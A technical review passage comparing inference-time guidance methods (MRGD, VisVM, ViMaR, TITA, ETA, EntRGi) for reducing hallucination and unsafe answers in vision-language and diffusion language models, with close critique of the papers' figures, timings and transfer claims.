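With the hallucination reward alone (w = 1), CHAIR_i fell by 70% on LLaVA-1.5, 25% on Llama and 29% on SmolVLM-2. Recall also fell, by 5.3 points on LLaVA-1.5 and about 2 points on the others. With the hallucination and recall rewards weighted equally, Llama and SmolVLM-2 hallucinated 18% fewer objects and lost almost no recall. The recall reward alone made all three models hallucinate more, since it doesn't penalize naming objects that aren't there.

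The gains on the newer models may have been smaller for reasons other than a poorer match with the guides. These models' captions contained far fewer invented objects to begin with, and Meta had already trained Llama on preferences that included visual accuracy. The newer models also sampled at a temperature of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for LLaVA-1.5, which gave the guides less varied sentences to choose from. With w = 1, all three models ended up between 4.3% and 4.6%, which may be close to the best these reward models can do.

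The guides may still have had an advantage on LLaVA-1.5, because some of the responses in their training data came from LLaVA models. Mañas and colleagues did not train a guide on captions from Llama or SmolVLM-2 to compare with the reused one, so the loss from transfer is unknown. But the reused guides clearly helped, including on a second benchmark, AMBER, which has 1,000 images. There, the share of invented objects fell from 7.6 to 3.4% for LLaVA-1.5, from 6.1 to 4.1% for Llama and from 5.3 to 3.8% for SmolVLM-2.

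The best weight w depended on the images. To reduce hallucinations in LLaVA-1.5 without losing recall, w had to be about 0.25 on COCO but could be 1 on AMBER. Mañas and colleagues attribute this to the detector, which found an average of 21 objects per image in COCO and 10 in AMBER. More detections make the recall reward smaller, so it needs more weight. An operator can move the reward models to a new base model but may have to tune w again for a new kind of image.

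Simpler methods were less effective. Prompting LLaVA-1.5 to include only verifiable details lowered its CHAIR_i from 15.05% to 13.50%, but a similar prompt slightly raised Llama's. Beam search, which keeps the 30 most probable partial captions at each step, gave 15.68%, so extra computation without a reward did not help. POVID, the best of the fine-tuned LLaVA models in the comparison, had a rate of 5.4%, but that figure comes from another paper, which may have used different decoding settings.

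The quality of the hallucination reward mattered more than the amount of training data. When Mañas and colleagues added 83,000 preference pairs to their original mix, the hallucination measure CHAIR_i rose from 5.34% to 7.83% at w = 0.5. SigLIP, a general model for matching images and text, reached 7.19% when used as the only guide, with no preference training, but it reduced recall more than the trained reward model did.

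### The price of 30 candidates

LLaVA-1.5 took 1.35 seconds to write an unguided caption on an A100 GPU. With MRGD, it took 6.79 seconds with ten candidates per sentence and 14.78 seconds with 30. Using 30 candidates took 11 times as long as unguided captioning but produced about 30 times as much text, because the software wrote the candidates in batches. Ten candidates lowered CHAIR_i to 5.76%, which is 88% of the improvement from 30 candidates in less than half the time.

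Choosing after every sentence was much more efficient than best-of-N. Choosing from five candidates per sentence led to fewer invented objects than choosing from 30 complete captions. An error in one sentence spoils only that candidate sentence, whereas best-of-N works only if at least one caption is good in every sentence.

Mañas and colleagues consider the overhead of scoring small because their reward models are much smaller than the base model. That holds for LLaVA-1.5 and Llama, but PaliGemma, the reward model, has more parameters than SmolVLM-2. An operator who chose SmolVLM-2 to save memory would more than double the memory needed for weights by adding the reward model. The paper reports timings only for LLaVA-1.5.

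### Predicting later hallucinations

MRGD scores only the text written so far. An accurate sentence can still lead the base model to a subject about which it tends to invent details. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Time Search with Vision Value Model for Improved Visual Comprehension*, therefore trained a value function, VisVM, to account for later sentences.

The immediate reward comes from CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors and gives matching pairs similar ones. The reward r for a sentence is the similarity between its vector and the image's. VisVM's training target adds the estimated value of the sentence that follows:

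target for V(sentence) = r(sentence) + γ · V(next sentence)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later sentences count. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the base model can write one of two sentences. The first has a CLIP similarity of 0.28, and the sentence that usually follows it has a value of 1.5, so its target is 1.63. The second has a similarity of 0.25, but the sentence that usually follows it has a value of 2.0, so its target is 2.05. Selecting by CLIP similarity alone would give the first sentence, while selecting by VisVM's value would give the second. CD-Q trains its prefix scorer on the same principle, one token at a time.

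To collect training data, Wang and colleagues had the base model write five captions for each of 9,215 images, then split the captions into 378,000 pairs of consecutive sentences. VisVM starts as a copy of the base model with a new output layer, so it is as large as the model it guides. During generation, the base model writes six candidates for each sentence, and the software keeps the one with the highest VisVM value.

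The table shows CHAIR_i with CHAIR_s in brackets, both in per cent, for 500 COCO images. Lower is better.

| Base model | Unguided | Guided by image-text similarity | Guided by VisVM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Next 7B | 5.9 (32.4) | 5.5 (28.4) | 4.6 (26.2) |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 5.5 (35.0) | 4.8 (29.4) | 3.7 (27.0) |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 5.2 (30.8) | 3.9 (27.3) | 3.3 (24.5) |

VisVM helped on all three models without making the captions less complete. On LLaVA-Next, coverage of the objects in the image rose from 63.9% to 66.8%. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations, gave similar results but used about seven times as much computation.

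Wang and colleagues trained a new VisVM for each base model on that model's own captions, so these results do not demonstrate transfer. A value function depends on how a particular model continues its text, so retraining is the safe choice. The similarity score does not depend on this. Used alone, it achieved 31 to 68% of VisVM's reduction in CHAIR_i.

One experiment isolates the benefit of looking ahead. LLaVA-Next wrote six candidate sentences, and either CLIP or VisVM chose one. LLaVA-Next then finished the caption without guidance. CHAIR_i was 5.7% after CLIP's choice and 5.3% after VisVM's, compared with 5.9% for ordinary decoding. CHAIR_s differed by 0.7 points between CLIP and VisVM, or three to four captions out of 500. A single choice has little effect, so most of VisVM's advantage must build up over the whole caption.

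### A two-stage search

Scoring many candidates after every sentence takes time. *Dual-Stage Value-Guided Inference with Margin-Based Reward Adjustment* (Deria, Dukre and colleagues, 2025) introduces ViMaR, a method meant to save some of that time by first choosing a complete caption and then repairing only its weak parts. ViMaR uses a value function of the same design as VisVM.

In the first stage, the base model writes 30 complete captions, six at each of five temperatures, and the value function picks the best. In the second stage, the software looks for sentences that match the image poorly and objects the caption leaves out. For each, the base model writes 30 new sentences, and the software inserts the one with the highest value. Deria and colleagues do not explain in detail how the software finds the missing objects.

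ViMaR also changes the reward used in training. If a sentence's CLIP similarity δ is at least 0.16, the reward is δ, as in VisVM. About 17% of the training sentences fall below this threshold. The preprint describes a negative penalty for them that grows with the gap, but its formula gives them a reward of 0.16 − δ, which is positive. Below the threshold, worse sentences therefore get higher rewards. A similarity of 0.15 earns 0.01, while a similarity of 0.003 earns 0.157, almost as much as a sentence at the threshold. Deria and colleagues again call the adjustment a penalty in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, so the intended reward is presumably δ − 0.16.

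The table shows their results with LLaVA-Next on an RTX A6000. Best-of-30 used GPT-4o to choose the caption.

| Method | CHAIR_i (%) | CHAIR_s (%) | Seconds per caption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided | 5.9 | 32.4 | 62 |
| Best-of-30 | 5.2 | 27.1 | 668 |
| CLIP-guided search | 5.5 | 28.4 | 286 |
| VisVM | 4.6 | 26.2 | 462 |
| ViMaR | 4.1 | 23.1 | 108 |

ViMaR was 4.3 times as fast as VisVM but took 74% longer than the unguided model. In a blind comparison on 300 images, human judges preferred ViMaR's captions to VisVM's in 64% of cases.

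Both the speed-up and the improvement in quality should be treated with caution. Deria and colleagues report hallucination figures for the first four methods that are identical to Wang and colleagues', although the two groups say their test images come from different COCO releases. If Deria and colleagues copied the figures, ViMaR captioned different images from the other methods. The two groups may also have run the VisVM search differently. Wang and colleagues used six candidates per sentence, while Deria and colleagues describe a version with 30, which would take longer.

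The time for best-of-30 is also puzzling, because ViMaR finished in less than a sixth of that time even though its first stage writes 30 complete captions too. GPT-4o's judging or a difference in batching might explain the gap, but the published timings do not separate these steps. Even the unguided time is surprisingly long, given that GenARM took about seven seconds to write 128 tokens with two seven-billion-parameter models on the same type of GPU in tests by Xu and colleagues.

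### Did ViMaR transfer?

Deria and colleagues trained ViMaR's value function only on LLaVA-Next, whose language model is Mistral 7B. They then applied it to LLaVA-OneVision, which uses Qwen2 7B as its language model. Scores rose on MM-Vet, MMBench, MMMU, MathVista and LLaVA-Wild, five tests of visual understanding:

| Test | LLaVA-OneVision | With ViMaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MM-Vet | 58.8 | 60.5 |
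| MMBench | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| MMMU | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| MathVista | 56.1 | 56.9 |
| LLaVA-Wild | 86.9 | 88.5 |

It is unclear whether guidance produced these results. The paper describes ViMaR as steering the new model's generation, but it reports the results under a heading for fine-tuning data, beside those of LLaVA-Next models fine-tuned on captions from different search methods. Several of the tests also consist mainly of multiple-choice questions, where a method for choosing caption sentences has little to choose between. If Deria and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision on ViMaR's captions, the gains show that the captions are good training data, not that ViMaR can steer a frozen model.

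The NeurIPS version adds a second new base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and reports consistently better captions for both. This result is plausible because the value function compares finished captions in the first stage, so it does not have to predict how an unfamiliar model will continue. However, it learned to score single sentences and may be less accurate on whole captions. MRGD remains the stronger evidence for transfer because its tests clearly compare frozen models with and without the same guides.

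### Guiding answers to harmful images

Ding and colleagues had already combined visual and text guides in 2024, using CLIP and an ordinary text reward model to make vision-language models refuse harmful requests more reliably. They argue that safety training on text does not cover images well because image vectors lie far from the vectors of any text token. When they replaced each image vector with that of the nearest text token, unsafe answers fell by 7%.

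Their method, ETA, begins with two checks. CLIP compares the image with a list of unsafe subjects, and the reward model scores the base model's ordinary answer. If either check finds no problem, the user gets that answer unchanged. If both do, the software starts the answer again with a fixed opening such as "As an AI assistant," and has the base model write five candidates for each further sentence. It keeps the candidate with the highest

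score = reward of the answer so far + (1/i) · CLIP similarity between the image and sentence i

The reward model scores safety without using the image, and the CLIP term favours sentences relevant to the image. The factor 1/i reduces CLIP's influence as the answer gets longer, since harmful content may follow a safe opening. The CLIP term is zero for the opening.

Ding and colleagues used the same guides on several base models. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers without and with ETA. SPA-VL contains harmful questions about images, and FigStep puts harmful instructions into the image as text. The last column covers images designed to break a model's safety training.

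| Base model | SPA-VL | FigStep | Adversarial images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 46.0 → 17.0 | 58.6 → 7.8 | 97.5 → 22.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 40.8 → 15.1 | 61.6 → 22.6 | 100.0 → 12.5 |
| InternVL-Chat 7B | 46.8 → 17.0 | 47.4 → 17.4 | 97.5 → 25.0 |
| InternLM-XComposer-2.5 7B | 27.6 → 14.0 | 22.6 → 6.0 | 7.5 → 5.0 |

ETA made every model safer, but reward guidance accounts for only part of the improvement. With LLaVA-1.5 7B on SPA-VL, the fixed opening alone lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 46.0% to 30.9%, the search alone lowered it to 32.1%, and the two together lowered it to 17.0%. Removing the CLIP term barely changed safety but lowered the helpfulness rating from 8.50 to 8.38 out of 10. Ding and colleagues also report improvements on Llama 3.2 Vision, which had already received safety training with images. All of these base models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results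 may not hold for current ones.

On ordinary questions, ETA added 0.05 to 0.14 seconds per answer, an increase of 22 to 64% over unguided answers, which took only 0.22 to 0.52 seconds. The overhead is low because the search seldom starts on harmless questions, and a flagged request would take longer. The reward model has eight billion parameters, slightly more than LLaVA-1.5 7B, and has to stay in memory even when no request needs the search.

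## Can a small vision-language model steer larger ones token by token?

TITA (Chen et al., 2026) runs a vision-language model with 1.5 billion parameters beside the base model and uses the small model's probabilities to adjust every token, as GenARM does for text. It generates each sentence once, whereas MRGD and VisVM generate several versions and choose one. On five base models, TITA reduced invented objects about as much as fine-tuning did, or more, and added only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds per query. Chen and colleagues also present the small model as independent of the model it steers, but their experiments don't establish that.

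### Preference pairs from altered images

TITA produces its preference data without anyone having to judge which of two answers is better. For each image and question, a vision-language model first gives its usual answer, which becomes the rejected response. TITA then makes altered copies of the image, and the model answers the same question about each copy. The model merges these answers into one, which becomes the preferred response. The standard set-up uses three alterations: moderate noise, doubled contrast and lighter shadows. The questions come from TextVQA and OCR-VQA, two datasets that test whether a model can read text in images.

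Each altered copy tends to bring out different details. In one example, the merged description of a street mentions a red traffic light and a billboard that the original answer omits. GPT-4o preferred the merged answer in 97% of TextVQA pairs and 85% of OCR-VQA pairs. But in the paper's formula, the merging step receives only the answers, not the image, so an error in any answer can end up in the preferred response.

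An earlier method, SeVa, used altered images in the opposite way, treating the answer to the original image as the preferred response and the answer to an altered copy as the rejected one. *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (2024), which introduced SeVa, describes how LLaVA-7B generates the pairs and then trains on them with DPO. A year later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPE*, used pairs with merged answers to fine-tune base models with DPO. Largely the same researchers then developed TITA, which uses such pairs to train a small guide, TinyLLaVA-1.5B, and leaves the base model frozen.

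The guide is an autoregressive reward model with the same training loss as GenARM's. An answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, which falls with every additional token. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, and merged answers are sometimes longer. Suppose the guide gives every token a probability of 0.5, the preferred answer has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20. The sums are −27.7 and −13.9. At the paper's scale of 0.1, the guide initially gives the preferred answer a 20% chance of winning. Training has to reverse this, which it can do by lowering the probability of ending an answer early. Some of what the guide learns may therefore be thoroughness rather than accuracy. DPO has less of this problem because it compares each probability with the one before training, which cancels much of the effect of length.

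### Two printed versions of the sampling rule

The main text gives GenARM's rule, with λ as the guidance strength:

new probability of v ∝ base(v | prefix) · guide(v | prefix)^λ

A table that compares TITA with other decoding methods prints a different rule:

score(v) = λ · log base(v | prefix) + (1 − λ) · log guide(v | prefix)

TITA always picks the most probable token, so only the ratio of the guide's weight to the base model's matters. This ratio is λ in the first rule and (1 − λ)/λ in the second. At λ = 0.6, the setting that worked best, the ratios are 0.60 and 0.67, so the two rules would nearly always pick the same token, but at λ = 0.2 the ratios are 0.2 and 4. At λ = 0, the first rule uses only the base model and the second uses only the guide. In the 2025 preprint by Chen and colleagues, the MMVet score at λ = 0 was 30.3, almost the same as the base model's 30.5, so the experiments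 presumably used the first rule.

The abstract describes the guidance in yet another way, as a log ratio between the guide's probabilities and the base model's, but neither printed rule contains such a ratio. Unlike proxy tuning, which uses only what tuning changed in the small model, TITA multiplies by the guide's full probabilities, so TinyLLaVA's general strengths and weaknesses also affect the output. Some of the improvement could come from combining two models that make different mistakes. Using a version of TinyLLaVA from before its preference training as the guide would show how much, but the paper doesn't include that test.

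Chen and colleagues describe values of λ between 0.5 and 0.7 as robust and transferable because scores on MMVet and on POPE, a hallucination test, both peaked at 0.6. The scores match those of LLaVA-1.5 7B, so the experiment shows that the setting transfers between tasks, not between base models. The experiment also used the same benchmarks as the headline results, which may slightly inflate those results.

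### Gains on five base models

The table shows scores without and with TITA. MMVet has 218 questions that test skills such as recognition, reading and spatial reasoning. POPE has 8,440 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. CHAIR_i is the percentage of invented objects, so lower is better.

| Base model | MMVet | POPE | CHAIR_i |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 30.5 → 39.1 | 85.9 → 91.7 | 14.9 → 5.6 |
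| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 35.4 → 42.3 | 85.9 → 92.6 | 14.1 → 6.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 85.5 → 89.1 | 91.5 → 97.5 | 23.5 → 12.2 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 83.1 → 87.7 | 88.7 → 96.3 | 27.7 → 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 27B | 52.8 → 57.3 | 88.8 → 94.7 | 16.7 → 4.9 |

The POPE results are the most convincing because the test is large and a yes-or-no answer can't score better by being longer or shorter. MMVet has only 218 questions, so the choice of questions alone can move a score of 85 by as much as two and a half points. This makes the gain of 3.6 on Qwen3-VL less certain than the gain of 8.6 on LLaVA-1.5 7B. Repeated runs on that model varied by only about 0.3 points, but they all used the same questions.

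On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the largest gains on MMVet were in writing (19.7 to 34.5) and knowledge (17.7 to 30.7), while the mathematics score stayed at 7.7. A guide with 1.5 billion parameters probably doesn't know more than the model it steers, so fuller answers may explain part of the gain in knowledge. That would fit how the researchers built the training pairs.

The CHAIR results are harder to interpret because the paper reports neither recall nor caption length. It is also odd that, without guidance, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 describe objects that aren't in the image more often than LLaVA-1.5, which is two years older. In the preprint, the earlier Qwen2.5-VL 7B started at 9.4%, and TITA lowered that to 3.8%. Longer captions might explain the newer models' high rates.

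Two CHAIR figures changed between the preprint and the published version:

- DeepSeek-VL2's starting CHAIR_i is 11.7% in the preprint's table and in the published text, but 16.7% in the published table. The text describes a drop of 58%, which matches 11.7, whereas 16.7 would make it 71%. The lower figure is the safer one. The published table also gives 16.7 as another method's score in the neighbouring CHAIR_s column, so a copying error is possible.
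- On LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of captions with an invented object (CHAIR_s) was 20.3% with TITA in the preprint and 16.3% in the published version. The other TITA scores for this model did not change. MARINE, a decoding method that needs no training, scored 17.8% in both versions, so the change moved TITA from behind MARINE to ahead of it. The published paper does not explain the revision.

Chen and colleagues attribute TITA's success to a stronger visual signal. In Qwen3-VL, they found that visual information contributes about half as strongly to predicting invented objects as to predicting real ones, which gives the model's language habits more influence. They also show attention maps in which the guided model focuses more closely on the relevant parts of the image. But the guide acts only after the base model's forward pass, so for the same prefix, the base model's attention is identical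 with and without guidance. Attention can differ only because the guided text differs, so the sharper focus results from better token choices and doesn't explain them.

### What the guide adds to each query

Most of the competing methods in the paper check or revise a complete answer. Critic-V uses a second model to criticise the first one's reasoning, MM-Verify checks the reasoning, and Sherlock has the model correct itself. The table shows the average seconds per query on an A100 GPU.

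| Base model | Unguided | TITA | MM-Verify | Critic-V | Sherlock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 21.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 2.7 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 14.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 | 21.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 27B | 3.9 | 4.2 | 17.0 | 23.5 | 54.2 |

The critics took 3.7 to 13.5 times as long as TITA and usually scored lower, though Sherlock did slightly better on InternVL3.5, with 88.2 on MMVet compared with TITA's 87.7. However, all three critics were built for multi-step reasoning, which takes time. Sentence-level search would have been a more relevant comparison for hallucinations. In separate tests on LLaVA-1.5 7B, MRGD with ten candidates reached a CHAIR_i of 5.8% in 6.8 seconds per caption, close to TITA's 5.6% in 1.6 seconds. The two papers may have used different images and caption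 lengths, but such a large time gap probably reflects a real difference between the methods.

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the paper reports 8.68 trillion operations per query without guidance and 10.54 trillion with it, an increase of 21%. The increase exactly matches the ratio of the two models' sizes, 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the figure looks like it was calculated from parameter counts. The overhead is low because the guide is small. Chen and colleagues attribute it to scoring each token with a single number, but the guide still has to make a full forward pass for every token. MARINE needs a second pass through the base model, which doubles the computation to 17.36 trillion operations.

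Guidance increased the measured time from 1.5 to 1.6 seconds, or 7%, which is less than expected from the added computation. If the two models ran one after the other, the GPU would have to read about 21% more weights for every token, and in the Anchored Decoding tests a small guide caused more delay than expected from its computation. Rounding explains some of the difference, because the true increase could be anywhere from zero to 0.2 seconds. Fixed overhead that guidance doesn't affect, or shorter answers, could explain the rest. The tests processed four queries at a time, far fewer than a busy server would handle.

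The paper does not report memory use. At 16 bits per weight, the guide's 1.5 billion parameters take 3 gigabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for a base model with 7 billion parameters and 54 for one with 27 billion. The guide also needs its own KV cache for both the image and the text.

### Did one guide serve every model?

Chen and colleagues write that they train the guide without relying on any particular target model, and that it doesn't need retraining for a new one. The loss function is independent of the target model, since it contains only the guide's probabilities, but the training data does not seem to be. In the formulas and the pseudocode, the same symbol stands for the model that generates both the rejected and the preferred answers and for the model that TITA later steers, which is labeled the target model in the pseudocode. Chen and colleagues also describe the rejected response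 as the target model's original output.

The training times also suggest that the three base models did not all share one guide. The paper lists 0.4 hours for LLaVA-1.5 7B, 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5 13B and 0.4 for Qwen3-VL, but a single guide would have a single training time. The most natural reading is that each base model generated its own pairs and had its own copy of TinyLLaVA trained on them. However, neither the main text nor the appendix specifies which model generated the pairs for each experiment or whether any two base models shared a guide.

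On this reading, TITA is a method that works on many architectures, but the results don't show that a guide transfers between them. The result would be more impressive if one guide served all five models. It would mean that a guide trained on LLaVA-1.5's answers improved Qwen3-VL, even though Qwen3-VL scores almost three times as high on MMVet and the conversion between their tokenizers is inexact. Testing this would take little compute. Researchers could train one guide on LLaVA's pairs and another on Qwen3-VL's, then compare how well each steers Qwen3-VL.

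The evidence for reuse is clearer in GenARM. Xu and colleagues trained their Tulu 2 guide on a public preference dataset, so the larger models it steered were not used in its training. They also steered the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model with two guides built from its seven-billion-parameter version, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. In each case, the guides and the models they steered belonged to the same family and handled only text.

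TITA's text experiment comes closest to this. A guide built from Llama 3.2 1B steered the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1, and the paper's wording suggests that it was the same guide both times. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 69.4 to 74.8 for the 8B model and from 82.0 to 86.4 for the 70B model. A gain of more than four points on a knowledge test is surprising from a guide one seventieth the size of the base model, and the paper gives no details of the guide's training data that would help explain it.

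### DPO on the same data

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on the same pairs used for TITA, with both DPO and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate the preferred answers. Comparing these models with TITA separates the effect of the guidance from the effect of data quality.

| Base model | Method | Training (hours) | MMVet | MMBench | POPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
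| LLaVA-1.5 13B | SFT | 3.4 | 39.6 | 68.0 | 89.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | DPO | 11.0 | 42.5 | 68.1 | 92.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | TITA | 0.6 | 42.3 | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | SFT | 3.9 | 86.7 | 86.5 | 93.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | DPO | 7.5 | 89.4 | 88.3 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | TITA | 0.4 | 89.1 | 88.3 | 97.5 |

TITA and DPO are nearly tied. With Qwen3-VL, DPO leads by 0.3 points on MMVet, which is less than one of the 218 questions. TITA does better against DPO than ARGS or Transfer Q did in the text experiments, and about as well as GenARM did.

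The table leaves out LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model behind TITA's headline result, but SHAPE applied DPO to that model with the same kind of merged pairs from the same two datasets. SHAPE scored 41.8 on MMVet and 93.9 on POPE, compared with TITA's 39.1 and 91.7. On the 13B model, SHAPE's lead on MMVet was only half a point. The comparison is not exact, because SHAPE allows several rounds of training in which the improved model writes new pairs, but it suggests that fine-tuning can still get more out of such data, at least on the smaller model.

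### How many queries before retraining is cheaper?

Guidance saves computation once, during training, and then costs extra on every query. The two balance when

number of queries = GPU time saved in training / extra GPU time per query

For Qwen3-VL, DPO took 7.1 hours longer than training the guide, which used eight A100 GPUs. If DPO also used eight, training the guide instead saves 56.8 GPU-hours, or about 204,000 GPU-seconds. Guidance adds 0.2 seconds per query, so it uses up that saving after about a million queries. For LLaVA-1.5 13B, with 10.4 hours saved and 0.1 seconds added per query, this happens after about three million.

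The paper does not say how many GPUs DPO used, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| GPUs used for DPO | GPU-hours saved | Break-even (queries) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 56.8 | 1,020,000 |
| 4 | 26.8 | 480,000 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 210,000 |

Some evidence favours the bottom row. In the *SHAPE* paper, generating 16,000 pairs with LLaVA-1.5 7B and training on them took 3.71 hours on four A100s, or about 15 GPU-hours, which is equivalent to two GPUs running for 7.5 hours. That paper also lists 3.55 hours on four GPUs for SeVa, while the TITA paper lists 7.5 hours for SeVa on the same base model, which would again fit two GPUs. If so, training the guide took about a fifth as much compute as DPO, not the 5% that Chen and colleagues report.

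Rounding adds more uncertainty, because an increase from 1.4 to 1.6 seconds could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, which puts the eight-GPU figure between 680,000 and two million queries. It is also unclear whether the 1.6 seconds apply to one query or to a batch of four. If they apply to a batch, the break-even point would be four times as high, but the server would also process queries four times as fast.

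Working in days avoids the batch problem. Guidance takes 0.2 of every 1.6 seconds, an eighth of the GPU's time, so a GPU in constant use would use up 56.8 saved hours in 19 days and 11.8 saved hours in four. DPO uses less GPU time for a popular service that keeps the same model and preferences for months. The guide uses less for a model with little traffic or for preferences that change every week. It also suits an operator whose GPUs can run a large model but lack the memory to train it.

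Transferring the guide between models changes this calculation little. Training a guide takes 3.2 GPU-hours, so sharing one among five base models would save about 13 GPU-hours in total and raise the break-even point for each model from 1.02 to 1.07 million queries. Reuse would save far more with a guide like VisVM, which is as large as the model it steers.

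## Does guidance work on models that do not write left to right?

Guidance works on models that do not write left to right, but the methods have to change. A masked diffusion language model fills in a response in almost any order, so there is no "next token" for a guide like GenARM's to adjust. Researchers instead have the base model draft the whole text, score the draft with an ordinary reward model and adjust the model's predictions for all the gaps at once. This has worked on two diffusion models without retraining the reward model, but it is slow, and an independent judge rates the guided answers only slightly higher than unguided ones.

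### How a masked diffusion model writes

The response starts as a row of blanks, for example 128. At each step, the model takes the prompt, the tokens already in place and the remaining blanks, and predicts a probability distribution over tokens for every blank. The software usually picks the blank whose distribution has the lowest entropy, draws a token for it and runs the model again. Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, the two open models in most of these experiments, work this way. Both are fairly small, and *LLaDA2.0* (2025) extends the approach to 100 billion parameters.

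Filling in several blanks per step saves time, but the model predicts each blank separately. Suppose the text is "The capital of ___ is ___", and the model assigns equal probability to France and Italy for the first blank and to Paris and Rome for the second. If the software fills in both at once, the sentence will be false half the time. The model can predict "Paris" if the software fills in "France" first and then runs the model again.

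Mistakes are also permanent, because standard decoding never changes a token it has placed. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Accurate Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, inserted errors into answers to subtraction problems and found that the average entropy of the model's later predictions rose from 0.24 to 1.69. Because higher entropy can signal a mistake, their method tries two or three choices of which blanks to fill in next and favours those that leave the model most certain about the rest. This improved accuracy by up to 4 points on grade-school mathematics and up to 8 on a programming test. The method needs no reward model but takes two to three times the computation.

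A model that does not write left to right may, partway through a response, have filled in only the third, tenth and fortieth tokens. GenARM's guide can't use such a text because it predicts the next token from an unbroken prefix, and an ordinary reward model is not trained on texts with gaps. Best-of-N still works because it scores only finished responses.

### Scoring a draft of the whole text

The exact rule for the next token has a counterpart for diffusion models. Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, writes it for a step from one partly filled-in text to the next:

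target(next text | current text) ∝ base(next text | current text) · F(next text)

F is again the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's completions, and there are far too many of them to add up. But one forward pass of a diffusion model gives predictions for all the blanks, so the software can draw a token for each and have a complete draft for the reward model to score.

A single draft gives a poor estimate because the model predicts each blank separately, so the draft may say, for example, that Rome is the capital of France. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked such estimates on a model that generates DNA sequences. The error shrank steadily as the number of drafts rose from 5 to 50. Scoring the predicted probabilities directly, without drawing any tokens, gave biased estimates even near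 the end of generation.

The reward model's gradient provides more information than its score, because it estimates how each blank should change to raise the reward. GGRO uses a gradient to choose one replacement token. For diffusion models, gradient guidance adjusts the score of every token v at every blank i:

new score(i, v) = base score(i, v) + guidance(i, v)

Slightly raising a token's probability usually doesn't change which token is drawn, so the reward stays the same. The software therefore needs an input that varies smoothly with the probabilities. A reward model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, before processing it. Suppose a blank is 70% likely to be "safe" and 30% likely to be "risky". The software can feed the reward model a soft token, which is 0.7 times the embedding of "safe" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "risky", so that changing the probabilities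 changes the reward.

Soft tokens are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, especially when they blend hundreds of words. An earlier method, APS, avoids this problem by giving the reward model the embedding of a single sampled token (a hard token). But it calculates the gradient as if the input were soft, so the gradient doesn't match the input the reward model received.

### Mixing soft and hard tokens

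EntRGi, the method in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, combines the two:

input = (1 − w) · soft + w · hard, where w = H / log K

H is the entropy of the prediction for that blank, and K is the size of the vocabulary. The highest possible entropy, log K, is about 11 here. At an entropy of 0.55, w is 0.05, so the input is almost entirely soft. This does little harm, because a confident prediction is already close to a single token. At an entropy of 5, w is 0.45, so the hard token makes up nearly half of the input.

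By construction, the mixture is closer than a hard token to the soft token used for the gradient. It is less certain that the reward model can process the mixture meaningfully, since at an entropy of 5 more than half of the input is still a blend. The case for EntRGi therefore rests on experiments. In the main experiments, the software updated the predictions three times with the reward model's gradient before filling in each blank.

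The table shows results for Dream-7B with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, on prompts from three benchmarks for reward models. Each method generated four answers per prompt, and the first figure is the highest reward among them. The figure in brackets is a rating from 1 to 5 by LMUnit, a separate judge model.

| Method | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided (best-of-four) | 2.99 (4.15) | 1.65 (3.91) | 5.11 (4.02) |
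| Hard tokens (APS) | 3.62 (4.22) | 1.87 (3.93) | 5.11 (4.00) |
| Soft tokens | 3.95 (4.22) | 2.30 (3.97) | 5.45 (4.02) |
| EntRGi | 3.91 (4.25) | 2.44 (3.98) | 5.70 (4.04) |

EntRGi raised the reward by 0.6 to 0.9 points over best-of-four, but the same reward model both guided and scored the answers. The judge's ratings rose by only 0.02 to 0.10. Most of the benefit came from using gradients rather than from EntRGi's particular way of using them, since soft tokens alone did about as well on two of the three benchmarks.

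At a lower sampling temperature of 0.1, EntRGi's lead was larger, with a reward of 3.07 on RewardBench 2 compared with 0.18 for best-of-four. Best-of-four is a weak baseline at that temperature because its four answers are nearly alike.

### When the reward model has another tokenizer

Dream is built on a Qwen model, so its vocabulary matches that of the Qwen-based reward models. LLaDA has its own tokenizer, and about 55% of its tokens are missing from Qwen3's vocabulary and 45% from Llama 3.2's. EntRGi gives every missing token an embedding of zero. If a blank is 70% likely to be a shared token and 30% likely to be a missing one, the soft token is 0.7 times the shared token's embedding. The gradient provides no direct information about the missing token, whose probability changes only when the probabilities of other tokens change.

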